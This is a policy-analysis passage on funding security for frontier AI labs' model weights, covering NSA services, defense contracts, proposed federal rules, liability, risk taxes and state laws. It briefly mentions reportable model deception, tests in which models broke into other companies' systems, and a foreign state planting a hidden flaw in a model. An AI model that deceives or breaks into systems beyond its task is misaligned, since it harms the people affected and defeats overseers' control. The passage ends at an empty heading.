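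On December 8, 2026, the NSA confirmed that it was already working with AI labs. In a statement quoted in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026), the agency said that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting their models, research, and people." It said the collaboration would keep American technology secure, let companies develop it "at full speed with confidence," and advance research that improves national security.

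The statement does not name the labs, describe the services, or give their cost or legal basis. The voluntary collaboration in section 6601 could cover some of the work, but the NSA did not say whether it relies on that section. The agency was also defending itself, since *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes the statement as an apparent response to reports about NSA pressure on the labs. One such report, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), said the administration had asked the labs to pause some cryptography research. The agency did not say whether it had made such a request, according to *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The statement is therefore good evidence that a partnership exists but weak evidence of how much it protects.

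A week earlier, Feldman and colleagues had addressed their eight measures to the president in the online journal Just Security. Services suit a president who wants to act alone better than grants or tax credits do, because the agencies already report to the president and employ the necessary people, while new spending needs Congress. The article's premise is that the labs' security is a national responsibility, but someone who accepts that could equally favor subsidies or a legal standard.

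### What services leave unpaid

Mitch and colleagues do not expect much from services alone. They rate the security that four approaches would achieve. Mandatory government standards score "High," a program that approves developers for federal use scores "Medium," and industry-run certification scores "Medium-low." Self-regulation combined with the services described here scores "Low" because it helps only in certain areas and only the companies that choose to take part. Its advantage is that it puts little burden on the industry.

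These ratings are the team's judgment. It found too little public data on security in other industries to say which kind of regime works best. The low score applies to services used in place of rules, but a government could combine the two. In the team's own model of mandatory standards, government testers attack the labs' systems to check that the labs comply.

A company might spend a grant on protection it would have bought anyway, but it cannot divert services such as classified briefings and background checks to other purposes. It can still waste them by ignoring the briefings or leaving known weaknesses unfixed.

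Most of the expense comes from fixing security weaknesses. Suppose a red team finds that hundreds of employees' laptops can access the model weights. The government has paid for a few months of its testers' time, but the lab now has to rewrite software, build a separate network and accept slower research, and it may need a new building. Government briefings also don't reduce the price of shielded rooms or special chips.

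How much services would help therefore depends on why a lab's security falls short. If its executives underestimate the threat or don't know where their defenses are weak, services could achieve a lot for little money. If they understand the danger but fear that a competitor will overtake them while they deal with it, another warning will change little. The RAND team takes the second possibility seriously, because a lab in a close race may think security work slows it down.

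Services also depend on people who are hard to find. Mitch and colleagues reported in 2025 that government red teams had chronic trouble recruiting and keeping staff, and that demand from the military was high. CISA had lost some of its testers in that year's government cuts. The agency that handles clearances had a large but shrinking backlog of investigations.

If each of Nevo's quarterly tests took as long as CISA's eight-month operation, each lab would have two or three under way at any time, and five labs would need about 13 teams. Shorter tests would need fewer people, but the government would lose one of its advantages over commercial testers. Labs also recruit from the intelligence agencies, so they compete for the people who would be helping them. To expand these services, the government would probably have to raise pay, and the public would then pay for the labs' security through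 the agencies' budgets.

Agencies could reduce their workload by vetting only the few employees who can reach the weights or the most valuable research, and leave companies to vet the rest. Companies can catch some infiltrators without government vetting. Amazon has flagged nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives to get jobs there, according to a Nextgov/FCW headline.

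## Paying through defense and intelligence contracts

Test attacks and briefings show a lab its weaknesses but don't fund the fixes. A defense or intelligence agency can help with that cost when it buys access to a model, because it can require strong protection and pay for it through the contract price. Zelikow and colleagues liked this approach because a long service contract gives a company a reason to invest. Such a contract is also easier to defend in public than a grant because the agency gets a service for its money. The agency doesn't have to call the payment a subsidy, although it becomes one if the agency pays more than the service is worth to it.

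### How a supplier recovers security costs

Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government repays what the supplier spends on the work, usually with a fee added. The supplier may charge only "allowable" costs. Federal rules require these to be reasonable and related to the contract, and exclude some categories, such as lobbying. Security generally qualifies because the rules allow plant protection costs, including guards' pay, security equipment and the expense of meeting military requirements.

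How much the government pays depends on how the lab accounts for its security costs. If a lab hires guards for a room that serves a single contract, it charges the whole cost to that contract. A company-wide security team counts as overhead, which the lab spreads over all its work. If a lab spends $500 million a year on such overhead and cost-reimbursement contracts make up 2 percent of its business, the government pays $10 million and the lab has to cover the other $490 million from other sources.

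A shipbuilder that sells mostly to the navy can pass on most of its security costs this way, but a frontier lab cannot. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic's projected yearly revenue had reached $19 billion by March 2026. A $200 million defense contract spread evenly over two years would bring in $100 million a year, about 0.5% of that revenue.

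Under a fixed-price contract, the two sides agree on the price beforehand, so the supplier recovers its security costs only if the price is high enough. Agencies normally buy commercial products this way, without examining the supplier's costs.

Current government prices for AI are too low to cover much extra security. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) describes an agreement that waives the usual license fee of $15 per user per month for government users and halves usage prices. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government, announced that Anthropic would offer Claude to all three branches for $1 (GSA 2025). The labs may see these discounts as a way to win customers, but to recover the cost of an SL5 facility, a lab would have to sell secure inference as a separate, more expensive product.

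### What earlier security programs show

Companies that handle classified information have recovered security costs through contracts for decades. Since 1993 they have followed a single set of rules, the National Industrial Security Program. A company can join only if a government agency or an already cleared contractor sponsors it, which normally means the company is expected to do classified work. The government pays for background investigations of the company's staff. The company pays for its security officers, safes and secure rooms, and charges much of that to its contracts as overhead.

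The standard security clause in classified contracts also entitles the supplier to a price adjustment if the government changes the security requirements after signing and this raises the supplier's costs. The supplier gets no adjustment for requirements it knew about when it made its offer, so it has to include the cost of meeting them in its offer price.

The program works well for firms with steady government work. It offers a lab less because it protects government secrets, and model weights that a lab trains with its own money are normally not classified. The program therefore doesn't require the lab to protect those weights or give it a classified contract to which it could bill the cost.

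Smaller suppliers had a harder time with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the Pentagon's scheme for checking that contractors protect sensitive but unclassified data. In 2019 officials told contractors that security would be an allowable cost. That reassured firms with cost-reimbursement contracts, but many small suppliers sell parts or services at a fixed price to a larger contractor, so they cannot bill anyone separately for security. They also have to pay for the certification before they know whether they will win the work.

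The Pentagon's cost estimates intensified the dispute. For most contractors, the 2024 rule counted the cost of the assessment but not of the protection itself, because defense contracts had required that protection since 2017. Small firms replied that the protection was the expensive part. The assessment is also a heavier burden for small firms, because they pay nearly as much as larger ones but have far fewer sales. The Pentagon estimated that a middle-level outside assessment would cost about $105,000 for a small firm and $118,000 for a larger one. A frontier lab's small software and hardware suppliers could face the same problem if the lab has to pass its security requirements down to them.

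### What the Pentagon bought in 2025

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). The awards were prototype other transaction agreements. According to Calibre Defence's *Defence AI*, the Pentagon uses these flexible but binding agreements to fund research and prototypes without all the rules of a traditional contract.

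Public records also list the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements as "fixed amount." The companies receive agreed sums for agreed results, so the payment does not rise if they spend more on security. HigherGov's database entry for the OpenAI agreement, *HQ08832590012*, lists it as exempt from the federal cost accounting standards, which govern how large contractors assign overhead to government work.

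The ceiling is also far above what the Pentagon had committed. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that OpenAI's award came with just under $2 million. By the end of March 2026 the total had risen by one dollar, to $1,999,999, according to HigherGov, although the agreement now ran until June 2027. Poulson found that Cyber Command had paid OpenAI $3.5 million for training in the use of AI. HigherGov's entry covers one agreement and may omit classified orders, so the Pentagon's total spending with OpenAI could be higher.

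RAND estimates that one enterprise-scale secure inference data center would cost $277–345 million. Even the full $200 million would cover only 58 to 72 percent of that, and the sum committed by March would cover less than 1 percent. If the Pentagon spent all four ceilings on such facilities, it could pay for two, with some money left over.

But the agreements mostly buy things other than security. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of documents that the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. The companies promised to build prototypes, brief officials on their models, run seminars, take part in tabletop exercises and forecast the risks of coming models. The Intercept reports no payment for protecting model weights, but the government blacked out some items it added later, so the documents do not rule one out.

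In 2026 the Pentagon moved from AI prototypes to using AI on classified networks. OpenAI amended its agreement on February 27, and the new text allows its engineers to work alongside military staff. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a press release of May 1, lists eight companies that agreed to supply these networks: Google, OpenAI, SpaceX (which has absorbed xAI), Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and the startup Reflection. Anthropic is not on the list because of a dispute over limits on military use.

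Outsiders cannot tell whether the new agreements pay for security. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in a July letter to the defense secretary that the Pentagon had given "virtually no details" of the terms, and asked for the full text (Warren (2026)). The released documents are also uncertain evidence, because a government lawyer confirmed that one version of OpenAI's agreement was the signed contract and then withdrew the confirmation, according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle (2026)).

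A lab can also lose the Pentagon as a customer quickly. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that by September 2026 the department had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work from Anthropic to other suppliers. Emil Michael, the official in charge of research and engineering, wanted several suppliers because the leading model can change every month. Using several suppliers is sensible for the department, but it makes a secure facility a risky investment for a lab. RAND designed its facility for five years of operation, while the prototype agreements began with a term of two years or less. A lab would need a longer commitment, or the government could own the facility and let several labs run their models there.

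### Section 1513 and contractor certification

Section 1513 of the US defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the defense secretary to write a security framework for the AI that the Defense Department acquires and then impose it on contractors. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) reproduces the text.

The section covers the finished product as well as the model weights, source code, training data and details of the methods the company used to develop the system. The framework must address disloyal staff, counterfeit parts, tampering and theft. It must give priority to the most capable systems, and its strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of national security systems, the networks the government uses for classified and military work.

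The Pentagon is supposed to build on existing schemes, including CMMC, as far as possible. It would normally do this by amending the defense acquisition rules. But other transaction agreements, the kind the labs signed in 2025, are outside the main federal acquisition rules, so an amendment might not reach them. The section allows for this, because it applies to any company with a "contract or other agreement" to develop, deploy, store or host the AI and lets the secretary take "other similar action." Officials may have to negotiate the requirements into each agreement.

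The secretary must weigh the benefits of security against the harm of slowing AI development. The requirements should be narrowly tailored to each contractor's task, so a company that only hosts a model would have different duties from the one that trained it. The implementation plan must identify "funding mechanisms," but the section provides no money and does not specify whether the government or the contractor should pay.

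Section 1513 covers the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, but not the CIA. The same act calls for shared contract terms and testing standards for AI across all the intelligence agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

Implementation is at an early stage. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a law firm alert, notes that the section sets no deadline for the framework. The section requires only a status update to congressional committees by June 16, 2026, which the Pentagon does not have to publish. CMMC began with a December 2019 law and became final in autumn 2025, when many contractors were still unprepared. At the same pace, the AI requirements would arrive in late 2031, well after the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029.

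The Pentagon may also choose weak requirements. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, contrast the careful weighing that Congress asked for with a January memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared that "speed wins." They expect that Congress will have to press the department to take security seriously. In June the president ordered a review of procurement to bring in the most advanced models quickly and from several suppliers. An official under that pressure has little reason to insist on a standard the leading labs cannot meet.

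### Incident reports under S. 4656

A cheaper condition is to require contractors to report problems. U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed this in the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656). Companies that supply frontier models to the Pentagon would have 72 hours to report the theft of model weights, a foreign adversary's attempt to gain access, a supply-chain compromise or the poisoning of training data. They would have seven days to report serious vulnerabilities and worrying model behavior, such as deception.

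The duty would apply to any model that the contractor develops, trains or hosts. A lab would therefore have to report a theft from its research network even if the Pentagon had never used the stolen model. The Pentagon would pass the reports to the NSA's AI Security Center and Cyber Command, and would have to notify Congress within seven days. Existing contracts would need the new clause within 90 days of the bill becoming law.

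The government would learn from these reports how well its suppliers protect their weights, which it needs to know before it pays for more protection. But the bill does not fund security or set a standard for it, and a lab that monitors its network poorly may have little to report.

Gillibrand introduced the bill on June 2, 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee. Part of the idea could become law without the bill, through the next defense authorization act. Basumallik and colleagues noted in July that the House and Senate drafts of that act contained provisions on reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the department.

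### RAND's model of authorization for federal use

The government could go further and refuse to buy from any lab that has not passed a security review. Mitch and colleagues describe a possible program for all federal agencies that would extend FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for government use. It would not need an act of Congress, because the White House budget office could start it with a policy memo, followed by a new clause in the procurement rules.

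A lab would write a security plan and hire an accredited assessor to test its defenses. If the lab passed, it would receive an authorization lasting perhaps two years, during which it would have to scan for vulnerabilities, report incidents and undergo further audits. The program office could suspend or revoke the authorization if the lab failed to fix a problem. The required level of security would depend on the government data that the model handles.

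| Tier | Example of the data | Security required at the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Personnel and financial records | SL1 to SL3 |
| Moderate | Law enforcement or critical infrastructure data | SL4 |
| High | Secret and top secret intelligence | SL5 |

These tiers depend on how sensitive the data is, but a thief would care about how capable the model is. If a lab's most powerful model were used to sort personnel records, the lab would need no more than SL3, even though the model's weights would be as valuable to a foreign state as those of a model used to analyze intelligence.

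The high tier has the opposite problem. RAND defines the tiers by the harm that could follow if someone compromised the model during development, so the lab itself would need SL5, which is not yet possible for training. Applying the rule today would keep every frontier model off the secret networks that eight companies agreed in May to supply. An agency that wanted the models would probably apply the standard only to the copy on its own network.

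Mitch and colleagues think the program's main weakness is that it is voluntary. A lab can decline to sell to the government or seek only a low-tier authorization, and stricter requirements make either more likely. Companies would also have to pay for compliance. An agency could offset this by paying more for models from labs at SL4 or SL5, but the RAND study does not propose a premium. Without one, the program is closer to having companies pay for security themselves than to cost-sharing.

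### Which copy of the weights a contract protects

When an agency pays to secure the copy of a model on a classified network, it protects its own prompts and documents, along with any changes it has made to the model for military use. It also makes tampering with that copy harder. But the lab's own copy remains exposed, as it does with RAND's inference facility, and a spy can also try to steal the model from the commercial data centers that serve the public.

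The current government approval system already allows this gap. Mitch and colleagues point out that federal agencies have received models from OpenAI and Anthropic through approved cloud services, without the labs having to apply the full set of controls to the networks where they develop them. Such a purchase can meet the government's own needs well and still do little to prevent the theft of weights.

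The government could try to extend its requirements to the lab's training systems, which the broad definition in section 1513 seems to allow. Getting a lab to agree could be harder. If Ladish's guess is right, SL5 would take about a third of the lab's budget, while a contract like those of 2025 would bring in a tiny share of its revenue. Labs have other reasons to want defense work, such as influence and access to officials, but Anthropic still refused a follow-up agreement because of its terms on military use.

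Contracts fit better where the government is the main user, as it probably would be for a secure inference data center. If an agency commissions a model for its own use, it can pay to protect the training as well. For a commercial model, the agency could add a separate payment for specific protections at the lab, such as a secure enclave for the model's weights or hardware limits on outgoing data. Congress could see what that payment bought, but the payment would differ from a grant mainly in name.

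## The case for making the companies pay

Defense contracts bring in too little to secure a lab's main network, so most of the money has to come from elsewhere. Opponents of government funding argue that the lab should pay because it creates the models worth stealing and profits from them. The cost of security then becomes part of the price of the models, and the people who benefit from them bear it. Taxpayer funding would make dangerous models cheaper to build than they should be, and companies may build more of them as a result.

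The case for making companies pay appears mostly in proposals that give them duties without funding. Few people argue against public money itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that federal agencies should be able to set formal standards for developers and enforce them. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, proposed giving AI companies privileged access to the power grid only if they have verifiable security against foreign theft. A company in a hurry to power a data center might spend a lot on security to get that access, without any government funding.

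The law often expects people who keep dangerous things to guard them, as nuclear plant operators must. This is a reply to the objection that the thief would be a foreign state, and companies don't normally pay for their own defense against foreign states. The government would still handle some tasks, such as air defense.

This case also leaves intelligence to the government, which OpenAI accepts. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal AI law, which Khan (2026) examines clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, says the federal government has capabilities "that no private company can replicate," including access to classified intelligence. Someone who wants the companies to pay can accept this, because an agency can warn a lab about an attack without paying for the lab's guards or shielded rooms. The agency could also charge for the warning if Congress allowed it.

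### What the labs can afford

A leading lab could easily afford RAND's enterprise-scale inference facility, which would cost less than 2 percent of Anthropic's projected yearly revenue of $19 billion. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it had raised $30 billion. OpenAI and its partners announced plans in January 2025 to spend $500 billion on American data centers over four years.

Nobody can say whether a lab could pay for full-scale SL5 facilities on its own, because there is no good estimate of the extra cost of SL5. Even $20 billion, a low reading of Nevo's estimate, is more than Anthropic's projected revenue for a year, though it is only 4 percent of the planned spending by OpenAI and its partners.

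Revenue is also a poor measure of how much cash a lab has to spare. A lab that spends more than it earns has to pay for security with investors' money, and those investors could back a less careful competitor instead. A security rule that binds every leading lab makes it harder for them to do so, so the industry may be able to afford protection that no single lab would choose to buy.

Mitch and colleagues mention the labs' resources and technical expertise as reasons to think the labs could protect themselves without government help. But they doubt that labs in a race will do so voluntarily, so their most demanding proposal would require them to.

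### RAND's model of mandatory standards

Under this approach, which the RAND team calls SAFE-AI, Congress would turn CAISI into a regulator with the power to set security standards, inspect labs and punish violations. The president would appoint a five-member board to make the major decisions. Developers would report how many computing operations went into training each model, and the total would determine their duties. The team's thresholds are illustrative.

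| Training computation | Security the developer must provide | How the regulator checks |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁶ operations | Basic controls, plus protection that can be shown to work against state hackers | Regular audits, government test attacks, continuous reporting |
| 10²³ to 10²⁶ | A security plan that meets the basic controls | Yearly audits |
| Less than 10²³ | The basic controls | The developer registers its models and certifies itself |

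The amount of computation used to train a model is easy to measure, but it only roughly indicates how much a thief would gain by stealing the model. A developer that found a more efficient way to train could be placed in the middle tier even if its model were as valuable as any in the top tier.

The regulator would prescribe which basic controls a lab must install and how. For stricter controls, it would prescribe only the result, such as keeping state hackers away from the weights, and the lab would choose the method. Inspectors would visit sites, interview staff and check whether the lab follows its security plan. Labs would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours and submit a security report every quarter. Employees could report violations confidentially.

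A lab that failed an inspection would first get a deadline, perhaps 30 days for a critical failure and 90 for a moderate one. If it missed the deadline, the fines would depend on the severity:

- $100,000 to $500,000 for moderate violations, such as reporting an incident late
- $500,000 to $10 million for repeatedly failing to install core controls
- $10 million or more for critical violations, plus a daily penalty of, for instance, $5 million until the lab fixes the problem.

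The team suggests capping total fines at a share of yearly revenue, such as 2 percent. For a company with revenue of $19 billion, the cap would be $380 million, and fines for a critical violation would reach it after 74 days. The cap is slightly more than RAND's highest estimate of the cost of a secure inference data center, so the threat of a fine could persuade a lab to build one. But if compliance cost billions, the lab would save money by paying the fine. The regulator's power to halt training would matter more. Amodei called a delay of six weeks "very substantial," and a regulator could impose a longer one.

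Mitch and colleagues think companies would be more likely to comply with this model than with the other three approaches they compare, but it places the heaviest burden on the industry. They don't recommend it outright, because they think the choice should depend on how dangerous policymakers expect AI to become.

The team's "High" rating for the security this model would achieve needs qualification. The model's basic controls correspond roughly to SL3, which the leading labs have nearly reached, and its stricter standards correspond roughly to SL3 and SL4. It would raise the labs' security by about one level, which would still leave them exposed to a top-priority operation by a leading state. The public would still fund the inspectors and any government test attacks.

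No lab can yet train a model at SL5, so requiring that level instead would either stop frontier training or, if the regulator exempted every lab, achieve nothing. Even at the lower levels, this regulatory approach relies on detailed NIST standards that did not exist when the RAND team wrote. It would be sensible to start with what labs can already do and publish a schedule for raising the requirements.

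Such a schedule would also reduce the uncertainty about demand that Kraprayoon thinks holds back secure hardware. If the law required certain features from a known date, chipmakers could expect every leading lab to buy hardware with them. They would still be selling to only a few customers, and the research might fail. A mandate would therefore make some public research less necessary, but it would not replace work on methods that nobody has invented yet.

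### Liability and a tax on risk

If labs were liable for harm done with their stolen models, the government would not have to specify which protections they install. If thieves stole a model and used it to cause harm, the lab would owe damages to the victims. The lab would therefore have a reason to buy any protection that cost less than the damages it expected to avoid. In its blueprint, OpenAI accepts liability for severe harms, without a blanket exemption for companies that follow the rules. Khan points out that the blueprint states this as a single principle, which someone still has to turn into a workable standard.

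Courts would find it hard to hold a lab liable for harm from a model stolen by a foreign state. A victim would have to show that the state used that particular model and, under ordinary negligence law, that the lab had been careless. Spies try to leave no such evidence. A state might use the stolen model for espionage or weapons research for years, harming the public without giving any one person grounds to sue. In a catastrophe, the damages could also exceed the lab's assets, and compulsory insurance would help only up to the amount insurers were willing to cover. Liability is likely to work better when criminals obtain a model and injure identifiable people.

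A tax on risk would charge the lab before anything went wrong. Suppose a regulator estimates that a lab has a 10 percent chance each year of losing its weights, and that the loss would cost the public $20 billion. The tax would equal the expected harm, which is $2 billion a year. If the lab cut the chance to 4 percent, the tax would fall to $800 million, so the lab should be willing to spend up to $1.2 billion a year on protection to achieve that. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou. Unlike a security rule, it also makes the lab pay for the risk that remains, and the revenue could fund the government's work on security.

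Nobody knows either number. RAND's experts could not even agree whether the SL3 measures would stop the best attackers. A legislature could set lower tax rates for labs at higher security levels. The government would then need the same standards and inspectors as under the mandatory model, but a lab could choose to pay the higher rate and stay insecure.

### Rules that already leave the bill with companies

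Several governments have given developers duties without offering to pay for them. The duties differ in how much they require of a company's security.

| Rule | What the company must do | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish how it secures unreleased weights | No yearly audit |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Follow rules closely modeled on California's | No yearly audit |
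| Illinois's SB 315 | Publish how it secures unreleased weights | Yearly audit from 2028 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Protect its most capable models adequately | European Commission |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Set up controls on its models, a safety team and board oversight | Auditor hired by the company |

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), California's law covers the practices a company uses to stop insiders or outsiders from changing or transferring unreleased weights. It does not set a level of protection, so a company with modest security could comply by describing it honestly. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) states that the law is intended "to create more transparency" and that collective safety will depend in part on the developers.

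New York's legislature first passed a stronger bill that required reasonable cybersecurity protections, as Americans for Responsible Innovation noted with approval. The amended act uses the same core template as the laws of California and Illinois, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The amendments seem to have moved New York from requiring protection toward requiring disclosure.

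Illinois also requires a company to publish its practices for securing unreleased weights, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defines catastrophic risk to include harm from storing a model as well as from using it, so a theft from a lab's servers could fall within the definition. From 2028, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue will have to hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that a company can be fined as much as $1 million the first time it breaks the law and as much as $3 million after that. The maximum for a first violation is about half an hour's revenue for a company that takes in $19 billion a year.

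The audits are still worth having. Mitch and colleagues found that companies in other industries often broke security rules when nobody checked. When federal health officials began auditing hospitals and other organizations that hold medical records, they found that many lacked basic safeguards. A 2019 Pentagon audit found defense contractors without the multifactor login that the rules required. But according to the law firm Akerman, the Illinois auditors will test whether a developer follows its own stated protocols. A company that promises less will pass more easily, which gives it a reason to keep its promises vague.

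The European Union comes closest to requiring actual protection. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Fines can reach 3 percent of annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories name the attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. They also agree to specific protections for unreleased weights, such as encryption. The code leaves companies some room to decide whether to plan for the best state hackers, so it is weaker than an SL4 or SL5 requirement.

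The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed in September 2026, is about how models behave rather than the theft of their weights. It calls for controls on what models can do, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects the accord's wording to recent cases of models breaking into other companies' systems during tests. Mascellino's summary does not list theft of weights among the risks, and a lab could pass an audit of its model's behavior even while a spy was copying the model.

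Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX have since agreed to deadlines. They are to form their safety teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026, and have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies will pay for these measures, but the accord does not commit them to spending more on protecting weights.

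There is public pressure to ask more of AI companies. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a September poll in which 73 percent of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. It also reports that AI executives and investors were among the largest individual donors in 2025 to a political committee aligned with the president. Those donations may help explain why the accord relies on promises.

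The federal government has also used tougher methods, putting two Anthropic models under export controls in June 2026 until security improved, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. A company that cannot sell its newest model abroad has a strong reason to fix whatever officials object to, at its own expense. But officials had not published their framework for AI models by October, and Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered. A company cannot easily plan years of security spending around a standard that can change without notice.

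OpenAI wants Congress to adopt the common core of the state laws nationally and bar the states from regulating the same risks. Khan warns that Congress could override the state laws years before the federal system is ready. Even without that gap, copying the state laws would mostly create a national duty to disclose. Khan also notes that the blueprint leaves open who would pay for compliance.

### Competition from abroad

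Mitch and colleagues warn that strict requirements could slow American labs and help competitors in countries such as China, whose own rules may be looser. That delay has to be weighed against what a theft would give those competitors. Suppose the United States leads by eight months, which is within the range of estimates that The Cipher Brief cited, and a theft would wipe out the whole lead. A security rule that delays American labs by two months would then preserve more of the lead than it loses, on average, if it reduces the chance of a theft by more than 25 percentage points. A rule that delays them by only two weeks would need to reduce the chance by about 6 points. These figures leave out any harm the thief might do with the model, which would strengthen the case for the rule.

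A government can impose rules on foreign companies that want to sell in its market. The EU's duties apply to any developer that offers its models in Europe, wherever it is based, so a Chinese company with European customers has to meet them. The duties do not bind a foreign developer that sells only in its home country or works for its own government.

Public money would solve only part of the problem. It could pay for guards and buildings, which would help a lab compete with foreign rivals that have lower costs. But it would not make up for the time researchers lose if they have to work in isolated rooms and wait for approval to run their code.

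## Would companies spend too little without public money?

Most of the proposals assume that labs won't buy enough security on their own. If they would, governments would not need to pay for it or require it. *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), by the White House Council of Economic Advisers, makes a similar argument about business in general. It warns that cyberattacks harm outsiders and may therefore lead to "rational underinvestment" in security. A company that counts only its own losses will spend less on security than society would want.

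Mitch and colleagues studied seven sets of security rules in US industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and found that the bodies behind them also believed market forces alone would not produce enough protection. But a shared belief is weak evidence, and in the debate about AI labs this one combines three claims that need to be tested separately.

### Three reasons a lab might spend too little

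When someone steals or corrupts a lab's model, the lab bears only part of the harm. The rest falls on outsiders, and economists call it an externality. Nevo's plan for IFP gives the example of a foreign state that plants a hidden flaw in a model to exploit in wartime, which does not hurt the company's profits in peacetime. The policy researcher Miles Brundage points out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that the public may never learn of a break-in, in which case the company's reputation does not suffer either.

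Another claim is that security is a public good, which is true of only some security products. Every lab can use a published design for a secure network without leaving less for the others. The same is true of technical standards and of widely shared warnings about new attacks. No company can earn much from something its competitors can copy for free, so each may wait for another to pay for it.

Guards at a lab's door are a private good rather than a public one, because they cannot protect a competitor at the same time and the lab can refuse to lend them. If they stop a theft, people far away also benefit from greater safety, which is an externality. The lab already has some reason to hire them, because they keep its own property safe.

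Brundage suggests two shared products that governments could help pay for. One is open-source software that lets a lab's staff use and adjust a model without being able to copy its weights. The other is confidential computing that works for the largest models. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes a purpose-built device that would protect weights in hardware. It would be simpler than an ordinary AI chip, so engineers might be able to prove that it works as intended. The devices would be sold like any other product, but every lab could benefit from the research behind them.

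The third claim is that security slows labs down. Brundage thinks this delay is a bigger problem for them than the money. If fewer employees can reach the weights, fewer can help with the research. A lab could not accept a measure that halved its pace or annoyed its researchers so much that they left for a competitor. Ladish, in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, calls this a "tragedy of the commons," because the labs that spend the most on security put themselves at a disadvantage.

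Public money suits shared research and designs best, because no company can collect their full benefit. It does little about the race between labs, which a rule for all the leading ones would address better. A government can respond to harm to outsiders with a subsidy, a rule or a charge.

### A worked example

Suppose a security upgrade costs $1 billion and cuts the chance of theft over its lifetime from 20 to 5 percent. A theft would cost the lab $3 billion and society as a whole, including the lab, $30 billion. These figures are invented to illustrate the argument.

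| | The lab alone | Everyone, including the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a theft | $3 billion | $30 billion |
| Expected loss avoided (15 percent of that) | $0.45 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Cost of the upgrade | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Net result | –$0.55 billion | +$3.5 billion |

The lab declines the upgrade, and society forgoes a net gain of $3.5 billion. This underspending results from an externality, which justifies government intervention but does not settle who should pay. A subsidy of $0.55 billion would bring the lab to break-even. A mandate would produce the same upgrade, but the lab's owners or customers would bear the $0.55 billion.

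A lab doesn't always underspend on security when outsiders would get most of the benefit. If a theft would cost the lab itself more than about $6.7 billion, it would buy the upgrade without any help.

How much a lab loses when its model is stolen depends on who steals it. Criminals who published the weights would give the lab's customers a free substitute, while an intelligence service that used the model in secret might cost the lab very little. Labs therefore have the weakest commercial reason to defend themselves against the most capable attackers. Consistent with this, Ladish thought existing incentives might lead companies to reach SL3, and some to reach SL4, but were very unlikely to lead them to SL5.

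Economists have measured a gap of this size in the market for LoJack, a hidden device that helps police find stolen cars. Thieves can't tell which cars have it, so it discourages them from stealing any car in the area. In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2002) cite a study by Ayres and Levitt which found that buyers get less than 10 percent of the total benefit, compared with 10 percent for the lab in the example.

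*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) applies the same reasoning to companies that use AI. If a breach costs the company L and costs outsiders e times as much (9 times in the example above), the total loss is (1 + e)L. A company that ignores the loss to outsiders may protect its AI too little and also deploy more of it than is good for society. A security subsidy addresses only the first problem, while a charge for expected harm would also discourage excessive deployment.

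### How much security is worth buying

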